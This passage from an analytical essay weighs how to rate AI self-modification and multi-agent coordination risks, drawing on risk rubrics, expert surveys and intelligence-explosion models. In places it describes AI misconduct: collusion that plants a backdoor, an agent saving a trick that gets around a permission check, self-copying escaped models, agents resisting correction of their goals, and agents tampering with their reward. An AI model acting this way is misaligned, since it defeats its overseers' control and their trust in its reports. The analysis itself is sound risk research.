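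Anthropic's plans for this threshold are more modest. They include ambitious security research and central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats and suspicious behaviour. The company would also publish its findings, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert. It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

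Both promises depend on knowing what competitors have built and how well they protect it, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough, probably through national regulation with similar standards of evidence across countries.

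## What scoring rubrics and expert surveys say

Developers' thresholds apply to a few of the most capable models. A bank or government department that wants to run dozens of agents built on those models needs a quicker way to rate each one, such as a scoring rubric. Researchers who want to compare very different dangers, from fraud to loss of control, have surveyed panels of experts. Both methods turn human judgements into numbers, so the choice of categories and the arithmetic can change a rating even when the evidence stays the same.

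### How a rubric turns scores into a rating

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a rubric for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | A single task | The whole enterprise |
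| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous autonomous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Executes full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems or several domains |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
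| Control authority | Works alone | Orchestrates fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines nothing | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes |

A score of 2 lies in between. For control authority, an agent scores 2 if it supervises other agents without orchestrating whole fleets.

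The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels. At L1 the user directs every action, and at L5 the user can only watch. The tier then follows from these rules:

- High: any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5.
- Medium: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level L3 or L4 can also lift a borderline agent to medium.
- Low: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

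Suppose an agent orchestrates fleets of other agents but is harmless in every other respect. For example, a person approves each action, it keeps no memory, and it reads only public data. It scores 3 on one criterion and 1 on the other eleven, so its average is 14/12, or about 1.17. An assessor who used only the average, with a cut-off of 1.5, would call the agent low risk. Under the TrustX rule, it is high risk because of the single 3.

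One of Liu and colleagues' own examples, an assistant that answers questions from internal documents, has the same average of 14/12. It scores 2 each for persistence and data sensitivity and 1 for each of the other ten dimensions, and its rating is medium.

The average never affects the tier. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and one such score already puts the agent in the medium or high tier. The highest score alone therefore separates low from medium, although Liu and colleagues write that averaging helps to do this.

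The tier determines which controls they recommend. For a low-risk agent, these include documentation and audit logs. A medium-risk agent should also have safeguards such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. A high-risk agent should have third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and perhaps board approval.

### What the highest-score rule gains and loses

The rule prevents low scores on other dimensions from offsetting a dangerous one. With twelve dimensions, a single 3 raises the average by only 2/12, and an agent that scores 1 on everything else would need three 3s to reach 1.5. Adding more dimensions would dilute a high score further. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This makes sense for an agent that can make irreversible payments, since its lack of memory does not make those payments recoverable.

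The drawback of this scoring is a very crowded top tier. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Only one of them is low, 4,095 are medium, and the remaining 527,345, more than 99%, are high. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but of the seven typical agents Liu and colleagues score, four are high, three are medium and none is low. A decision support tool that only advises people is high because it may handle regulated data. That puts it in the same tier as a fully autonomous agent, although its average score is 1.42 and the autonomous agent's is 2.33. An organisation that can review only a few of its high-risk agents would have to go back to the averages to choose among them.

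The rule also magnifies mistakes. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong 3 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users may reach different results. An assessor who wants a product approved is instead tempted to score too low, since changing one 3 to a 2 may lower the whole rating.

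Liu and colleagues expect some readers to find the rule too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which has made clinicians more efficient. They answer that early warnings let developers build guardrails in time, and that products that ignore governance will not survive once the rules become binding. This is a prediction about regulation and doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

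A deeper limitation is that the TrustX rubric mostly measures what an agent is permitted to do. A weak model and a strong one get the same scores if they have the same permissions, memory and data. Under the developers' frameworks, by contrast, staff mainly test the model's ability.

### Coordination and self-modification in the rubrics

TrustX covers coordination in its control authority dimension, which includes agents that direct other agents. It also assigns a multi-agent system the highest tier of any of its members. Liu and colleagues reason that orchestration can spread the effects of a high-risk agent to an otherwise low-risk one.

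This inheritance rule accounts for danger that one agent brings to the group, but not for danger that arises only from the combination. For example, fifty agents, one in each department of a company, might exchange information on a shared message board. Each could harm at most its own department, so each scores 2 for blast radius. If nothing else scores higher, every agent is rated medium, and so is the group. An assessor who scored all fifty as one system would give it a 3, because together they could harm the whole company. Scoring control authority does not correct this, because none of the agents directs the others. The rule therefore suits assigned coordination with an orchestrator much better than spontaneous coordination among equals.

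Liu and colleagues plan to cover multi-agent systems more fully in future work. For now, a checklist at the end of the assessment includes "multi-agent coordination requirements", but ticking that box affects only the recommended controls.

The rubric has no separate dimension for self-modification. An agent that rewrites its scaffold would probably score 3 for persistence if its changes last, and 3 for temporal coupling if it works in a continuous feedback loop. But a shopping assistant that remembers a customer's shoe size for years would also score 3 for persistence. The self-modifying agent might score only 2 for action authority, because that is the score for modifying content, whether a memo or the agent's own code. The closest item is "adaptation", which means changing behaviour in response to feedback, but it is on a preliminary checklist that does not count towards the tier.

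Users are supposed to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment change, but they, like the developers' frameworks, may miss changes that the agent itself makes.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has a similarly named framework, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, also shortened to ARC. The framework, described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), traces risks to a system's components, design and capabilities. The components are an agent's model, tools, instructions and memory. The design includes the architecture that connects several agents, their access controls and the monitoring. The capabilities are 13 things that a system can do on its own, such as running code or making business transactions.

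An organisation then draws up a register of specific risks. Each entry links an element to a way it can fail and the resulting hazard, and lists technical controls. For collusion between a coding agent and its reviewer, an assessor could name the architecture as the element, misaligned agents as the failure and a backdoor in an application as the hazard. For a saved trick that gets around a permission check, the element would be memory, the failure would be agent failure and the hazard would be privilege escalation.

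This describes dangerous combinations better than TrustX does, because an entry can name the interaction itself. Delegation to other agents is one of the 13 capabilities, but self-modification is not. Khoo and colleagues write that cognitive capabilities include how a system learns from experience, but they list only planning, delegation and tool use. They also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This makes the register credible, but an organisation that follows the advice may leave out a failure until someone has demonstrated it.

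Both frameworks reverse the pattern in the developers' policies, which set thresholds for self-improvement but not for coordination. The most likely reason is that most organisations using these rubrics deploy models that other companies trained. They decide which agents to connect and what permissions to give them, but have little say over how developers build the next model. A rating therefore partly reflects what the assessor can control.

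### From test scores to expected harm

A tier such as "high" does not indicate how many people might be hurt or how likely that is. Estimating this is harder, but Luca Righetti attempted it for bioterrorism in a 2025 report for GovAI by converting capability test results into estimates of risk.

Any conversion of this kind needs at least four inputs: the number of attempts in a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI (p₀), the chance that it succeeds with AI (p₁), and the average harm from a success (H). If AI does not change the number of attempts, the extra expected harm is:

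N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

In an invented example, if there were 100 attempts a year, a model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and each success killed 10,000 people, the model would add 100 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. A capability test helps to estimate only p₁, the chance of success with the model's help. If there were 10 attempts a year instead, the estimate would fall to 200 with the same model score.

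For self-modification and coordination, most of these inputs are missing or hard even to define.

| Input | Bioterrorism | Self-modification | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A short record of past plots | No natural unit, since a developer may run the process continuously | An unknown number of groups, many of them private |
| Success without AI | Past failures and the skills required | No equivalent process without AI | Human teams, as a partial comparison |
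| Effect of AI | Trials of novices with and without a model | Research tasks and the pace of progress, both indirect | Trials of the same agents with and without communication |
| Harm from a success | Models of an outbreak | Depends on the abilities the system gains | Depends on what the group can do and reach |

Harm is the hardest of the four to estimate. Epidemiologists can model an outbreak of a known pathogen, but an estimate for self-improvement would have to include harm from the abilities it produces without counting the same deaths under both self-improvement and weapons. Coordination has the same problem. Researchers could still run the calculation with wide ranges, which would at least show which unknown matters most. Until someone does, a percentage for either class mainly reflects the beliefs of whoever gives it.

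### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they had relevant knowledge of.

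For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas, including damage to democracy and privacy. For deaths and financial losses the levels were:

1. Negligible: minor injuries at most, or a loss below $10,000.
2. Minor: injuries but no deaths, or a loss of up to $1 million.
3. Substantial: 1 to 99 deaths, or a loss of $1 million to $100 million.
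4. Severe: up to 1 million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion.
5. Catastrophic: more than 1 million deaths, or a loss of at least $100 billion.

The severity score is the average of the five levels, weighted by the probability an expert gives each one. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives an example in which an expert assigns the levels probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

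Saeri and colleagues asked about two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no further AI-specific safeguards. In that scenario, "dangerous capabilities" scored 3.49, tied with competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads to unsafe releases) and with weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Under "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the panel's estimate fell to 12%.

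Multi-agent risks, a separate item on the list, ranked outside the top five, so their score under business as usual was no higher than 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Only five other risks exceeded 10%, so the estimate for multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 21.6% included dangerous capabilities, and multi-agent risks again ranked outside the top five.

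The panel ranked dangerous capabilities above multi-agent risks. It is unclear how much this ranking means, partly because the five leading scores are within 0.05 of one another and ranking exaggerates such small differences. An average can also hide differences in the worst outcomes. Competitive dynamics had the same score as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe was 16.6%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The calculation also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the severe level alone runs from 100 deaths to a million.

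The 21.5% figure is not specifically the chance of a million deaths, because a loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy also counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. Thousands of deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but would reach only the fourth level on the scale Saeri and colleagues use.

### What the categories combine

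The panel's 3.49 rating covers a category of advanced capabilities much broader than self-improvement, although MIT Sloan's account of the study names self-improvement first among its examples. The category's definition lists deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Only AI development corresponds to the top of the self-modification ladder, and the definition doesn't mention agents that edit their own memory or scaffold.

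Saeri and colleagues print comments from five experts under dangerous capabilities. The comments cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and drone warfare, among other topics. None mentions AI systems that develop AI or copy themselves, although "recursive self-improvement" appears in a comment on a different risk, AI pursuing its own goals. One of the five experts argued that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Five comments are too few to show what all 120 self-declared experts had in mind, but concern about weapons clearly accounted for at least some of the score.

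The multi-agent risk category also combines conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses, and a lack of shared information and trust. Some of these are failures to coordinate. An expert who worried only about collusion could not indicate that in the score.

Multi-agent risks may also have scored lower because they cause harm through other risks. One panellist called them "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another expert gave lack of transparency a low score because other categories already covered its consequences. Anyone who reasoned the same way about coordination would have counted the harm from fifty cooperating hacking agents under cyberattacks, and the score for multi-agent risks would then understate how much coordination adds to the total risk. Other panellists treated coordination as a danger in its own right,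 and one was more concerned about many coordinated systems than about the sudden takeoff of a single one.

### Whose beliefs, and compared with what

Different people rated the two categories, so some of the difference in scores could come from who answered. For multi-agent risks, 109 experts claimed relevant expertise, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities.

Survey participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, perhaps most about their own specialities. They also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one used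 a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining the estimates this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask for a combined probability. Even so, a result this high is a reason to treat the percentages more as a way of comparing risks than as forecasts.

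The survey also left the baseline unclear, which is again the problem of marginal risk. A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post about the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. One panellist similarly asked, about unequal performance, whether the experts should estimate absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI.

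Seeing other people's answers may have changed panellists' opinions, for better or worse. One panellist first rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to multi-agent risks, then changed this to highly vulnerable after reading the other comments. The new rating may be better informed, but it is not independent of those comments.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about self-improvement much more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

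Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people described it as amplifying all other risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

Many of the same people doubted that progress would become explosive. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 considered automated research a leading risk and 16 expressed scepticism on technical grounds, so at least 11 held both views. Eleven interviewees raised limits on computing power and five raised limits on data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. These doubts are compatible with concern about automated research, which could make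 other dangers arrive sooner even without explosive progress.

The interviewees worried more about automated research because it could amplify other risks, and one called it "kind of like a superset worry". The Delphi panellist who called multi-agent risks a catalyst drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their amplifying effect, and did not consider them much of a risk in themselves. Before comparing ratings of the two classes, an assessor has to decide whether a capability's rating should include harm it causes through other capabilities.

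Field and colleagues say plainly that their interviewees were not a random sample. They invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, one of which was about self-improving models. The other ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues looked for dissenters, but people who have written about a danger, or whose friends think about it, are more likely than others to find it important. The interviews therefore don't show that 80% of AI researchers agree.

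Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen recent progress up close, and one recalled that earlier objections had often proved false. But people who already believe in automated research are also more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress. Academics face pressure too, and one interviewee said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being seen as cranks.

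Field and colleagues defined the systems in question as ones able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A good coding assistant might qualify, though it would fall far short of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The wording was loose enough to help people agree, since two researchers could both call automated research urgent while imagining very different systems.

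The counts are also less reliable than they look. The first author alone sorted the interviews into themes, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify people's positions for the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use, but in the detailed results the figure is half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly.

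The interviewees disagreed about whether governments or developers should set "red lines", limits that trigger a major response when AI crosses them. One forecasting researcher thought that the more concrete a limit becomes, the less closely it matches the intelligence explosion people fear. Scoring rubrics have the same difficulty. An assessor can easily check whether an agent has long-term memory, but learns little from this about whether the agent is using that memory to change itself in a dangerous way.

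## Arguments for treating self-modification as a high risk

One argument for rating self-modification as a high risk is that it could amplify other risks. Most of the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described automated research as amplifying every other risk from AI. A second argument is that the results of safety tests may no longer apply to a system once it has changed itself, and a third is that the system may change its goals. These arguments apply to different levels of self-modification, and one can fail while the others hold, so a high rating may be right for automated research and wrong for an agent that edits its notes.

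### Amplification

The amplification argument has four premises:

1. Some AI abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design pathogens, can cause severe harm once they are strong enough.
2. Research that improves AI in general also improves those abilities.
3. An AI system that does this research makes its successors better at it too, so progress speeds up.
4. Safeguards depend on people, laws and factories, which do not speed up as much.

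If all four are true, dangerous abilities will arrive before the defences against them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "adaptation lag". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

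The third premise is the most disputed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined it in 2025 with a simple feedback model, which Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, developed further. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including algorithms, data and scaffolds. Let S be the level of software and R the total research effort so far. The model assumes that:

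S ∝ R^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software doubles when total effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, their monthly effort is proportional to S, because software twice as good runs twice as many virtual researchers on the same chips.

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the workforce is now twice as large. Dividing by two gives the time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the last:

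2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r = 2, the simple model predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling and let r fall towards zero as software approaches that ceiling. They guess the ceiling is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

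They also account for researchers duplicating one another's work and sharing a fixed supply of chips, which changes the multiple to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). In the simple model p is 1, but under their median assumptions it is about 0.3. With r = 2, the first three doublings would then take 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months. Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1, but the speed-up is much more gradual.

### Estimates of the returns to research

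Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments to it.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts bring further gains | 4 |
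| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress initially speeds up. The result depends more on their adjustments than on the initial measurement of 1.4. Without the two upward adjustments, the next two would lower that figure to about 0.6, and the last would lower it further. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

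More recently, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The group of 22, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledges that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Computing power and the number of researchers have historically grown together, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from each.

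These estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They add up two effects. Existing algorithms may make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find more. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery by more than 1% in total.

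Cunningham and colleagues find that each additional point on a general index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold, though the figure has been rising.

### Limits on computing power and time

Research has become harder in most fields, because people make the easy discoveries first. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper, cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The parameter r already includes this effect. The more serious objection is that a much larger virtual workforce would have to wait for the same chips to run its experiments.

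Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by examining whether research labour can replace computing power, for example because better-chosen experiments make many others unnecessary. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is above 1 if the two can largely replace each other, and below 1 if each is of little use without the other. If it is below 1, an intelligence explosion would require every discovery to make the next one easier. Under that condition, human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

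The evidence on whether a limited supply of chips would break the loop is inconclusive. Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The version that counted total computing power estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means the loop could continue. The version that counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models estimated −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The analysis had only 27 observations, and it assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024.

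Tasks that only people can do may also hold back an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the gains from running AI more efficiently and the gains from letting it take over more kinds of tasks. The smaller of the two determines whether an explosion occurs. For example, a company could run a million copies of an AI researcher and still have to wait for the few people who can choose which large experiment to fund.

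Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes only three months. For later doublings to be faster, AI researchers would have to keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

These objections count against an explosion, but the amplification argument holds as long as progress accelerates enough to outpace the safeguards. Davidson and Houlden expect that when research is first fully automated, software will progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Suppose software was doubling every three months and the pace jumps eightfold, with r = 0.5 and p = 0.3. Progress slows with every doubling, but it returns to the old pace only after ten doublings, which take about 11 months in total instead of 30. Assessors therefore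 have little more than a third of the time they would otherwise have had, even though the loop fades. A severe shortage of chips could also make the initial jump smaller.

The second premise, that better AI raises every dangerous ability, is too broad. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might become much better at AI research without improving as much at other tasks. Chan and colleagues expect fast progress where an AI agent can check its own results quickly, as in programming, and slower progress where it needs physical experiments, as in biology. Self-improvement is therefore more likely to amplify cyberattacks than biological weapons, and AI could also speed up cyber defence.

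The argument also barely applies to milder forms of self-modification. An agent that keeps a list of useful tricks may do its job better, but it does not increase the number or skill of the researchers developing the next generation of models.

### Tests that expire

Self-modification can also make test results out of date, even if AI progress never accelerates. A test result describes one version of a system, with particular weights, tools, memory and scaffold. It is a guide to how later versions will behave only if they resemble the tested one in the ways that matter for safety. A system that makes lasting changes to itself may stop resembling the tested version without anyone noticing, so an assessor cannot rely on an old result.

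Changes that each look harmless can add up to a large risk when a system modifies itself often. Suppose that each change has a one in 1,000 chance of making a system unsafe, independently of the others. A developer that releases ten updates a year has about a 1% chance of releasing at least one such change. An agent that saves three changes to itself a day makes 1,095 in a year, which raises the chance to about 67%. Both percentages depend on the one in 1,000 figure, which is invented for illustration.

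One objection is that developers' updates can also make earlier tests outdated. Developers retrain models, rewrite their instructions and connect new tools, yet no one lists receiving these updates as a dangerous capability.

A developer knows when it is about to release an update and can hold it back for testing. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules for reassessing models depend on this. But when an agent saves a change to itself halfway through a job, there may be no release to hold back, and nobody may know that the system needs another test.

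This reply works only where nobody reviews the changes. If an operator tests each change before it takes effect and can undo it, a self-modifying agent need not be harder to assess than a model with ordinary updates. But a developer that barely reads the code its AI agents write may know little more about its next release than if the agents had modified themselves. The expiry argument therefore supports rating a system more by how well people review its changes, as in Chen and colleagues' three levels, than by its rung on the ladder.

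Review is especially difficult when AI improves rapidly inside a company, a situation that Clymer and colleagues describe. When they wrote in April 2025, the US and UK government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. A company could therefore build several generations of research agents, each with the help of the last, before any government tested one. Clymer and colleagues suggest evaluating internal models continuously and giving governments new legal powers to act quickly on the results.

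In the other situation, a model leaves its developer's control because someone steals it or it copies itself out. Earlier test results still apply to an exact copy, but not to one that keeps improving. Clymer and colleagues write that escaped agents "might be like ticking time bombs" that become extremely dangerous only after months or years. So a model could be worth guarding closely even if it was too weak to cause serious harm when its developer tested it.

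An assessor could also try to approve the process that makes the changes (f in Gao and colleagues' notation) instead of testing each version of the agent (Π). This is easy when the process is narrow, for example if an agent may reword its notes but cannot change its permissions. It is much harder when the agent can rewrite any of its code.

One theoretical design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, can rewrite all of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help it achieve its goal. The proof would protect people only if the original goal was good.

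### Changes of goal

The safety of a system depends on its goals as well as its capabilities. A system that can rewrite itself could in principle change its goal, and every later version would inherit the change. Over many versions, small unnoticed changes could add up to a goal that nobody would have approved.

Steve Omohundro gave a well-known reason to doubt this in 2008. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to. A keen chess player, for example, would refuse a pill that made losing as enjoyable as winning. If Omohundro is right, agents should become less likely to change their goals as they become more intelligent.

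In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that whether self-modification is harmful depends on how an agent values its own changes. They studied idealised agents that can replace their utility function, which gives each situation a score from 0 to 1, or their policy, which selects each action. An agent adds up the scores it expects, discounting each by a factor γ for every step into the future.

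In one of their examples, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a command that sets its score to 1 whatever happens on the board. Let γ be 0.9, so that a score of 1 on every move is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose that honest play earns 0.5 a move on average, worth 5. After the change the agent no longer cares about chess, so by the original scoring it earns only 0.1 a move, worth 1. Everitt and colleagues' three types of agent value the moves after the change as follows:

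| Agent | How it values the future | If it keeps its goal | If it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, as if its behaviour would stay the same | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for the change in its behaviour | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted, and Everitt and colleagues prove that any change it makes to itself leaves its choices as good as before, judged by its original goal.

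A realistic agent is not necessarily safe. It will resist if its designers try to correct a wrongly specified goal. It may also remove its own ability to learn or explore if learning or exploring would lower its expected score. The proof does not rule out cheating at chess, because the agent could leave its goal alone and alter the chess program to report wins.

Omohundro's argument and the theorems do not apply directly to trained language models. Both assume an agent that consistently pursues a definite goal, and Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each change will do to it. Nobody has found a utility function among the billions of numbers a language model learns in training, and the model may predict the effects of changes to itself badly or never consider them.

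The theorems also use a narrower definition of self-modification. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, an agent that learns from experience by a fixed rule follows one policy throughout, so it has not modified itself. A model that saves notes and reads them later would probably count as learning in this sense. The results apply better to the higher rungs, where a system rewrites its code or weights.

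The ignorant agent is probably the closest of the three types to today's coding agents. An agent can store a way around a permission check, as in Gong and colleagues' example, without wanting a different goal or considering how its later versions will use the trick. This kind of drift is plausible without any theory of ideal agents, but only experiments can show how often it happens or how far it goes.

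### When a rival faces the same choice

A developer might accept all three arguments and still start recursive self-improvement because it expects a rival to do so. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses this choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player that starts gains 1, but each start causes expected damage d to both players.

Starting two self-modification projects would be twice as dangerous as starting one if each could cause a separate accident. The second project would add no risk if such projects either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody yet knows which.

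| Who starts | Payoffs if the risks add up | Payoffs if a second start adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2d each | 1 − d each |
| Only one | 1 − d for the starter, −d for the other | 1 − d for the starter, −d for the other |
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each |

If the risks are additive, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − d, whatever the rival does. Conitzer works through three values of the damage d. At d = 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2. At d = 3/4, each still does better by starting, but both lose 1/2, when they would have lost nothing if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as is every case with d between 1/2 and 1. At d = 3/2, neither starts, because starting is a mistake even for a player that cares only about itself.

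If a second start adds no risk, d = 3/2 leads to a different result. A player whose rival has already started loses 1/2 by joining in and 3/2 by holding back. A player whose rival holds back loses 1/2 by starting and nothing by holding back too. Both starting and neither starting are therefore stable outcomes, and both players prefer that neither starts.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is burning candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suggests that AI companies could end up with the worse outcome because everyone is used to everyone else pushing ahead.

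In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house case, a player that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to start, so reliable ways to check on each other might be enough. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is strongest in this second case, but an agreement to pause together would also be easiest to keep there.

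The game is very simple. Both players suffer equally, each decides once, and each player's success affects the other only through the shared damage. No one has a good estimate of d.

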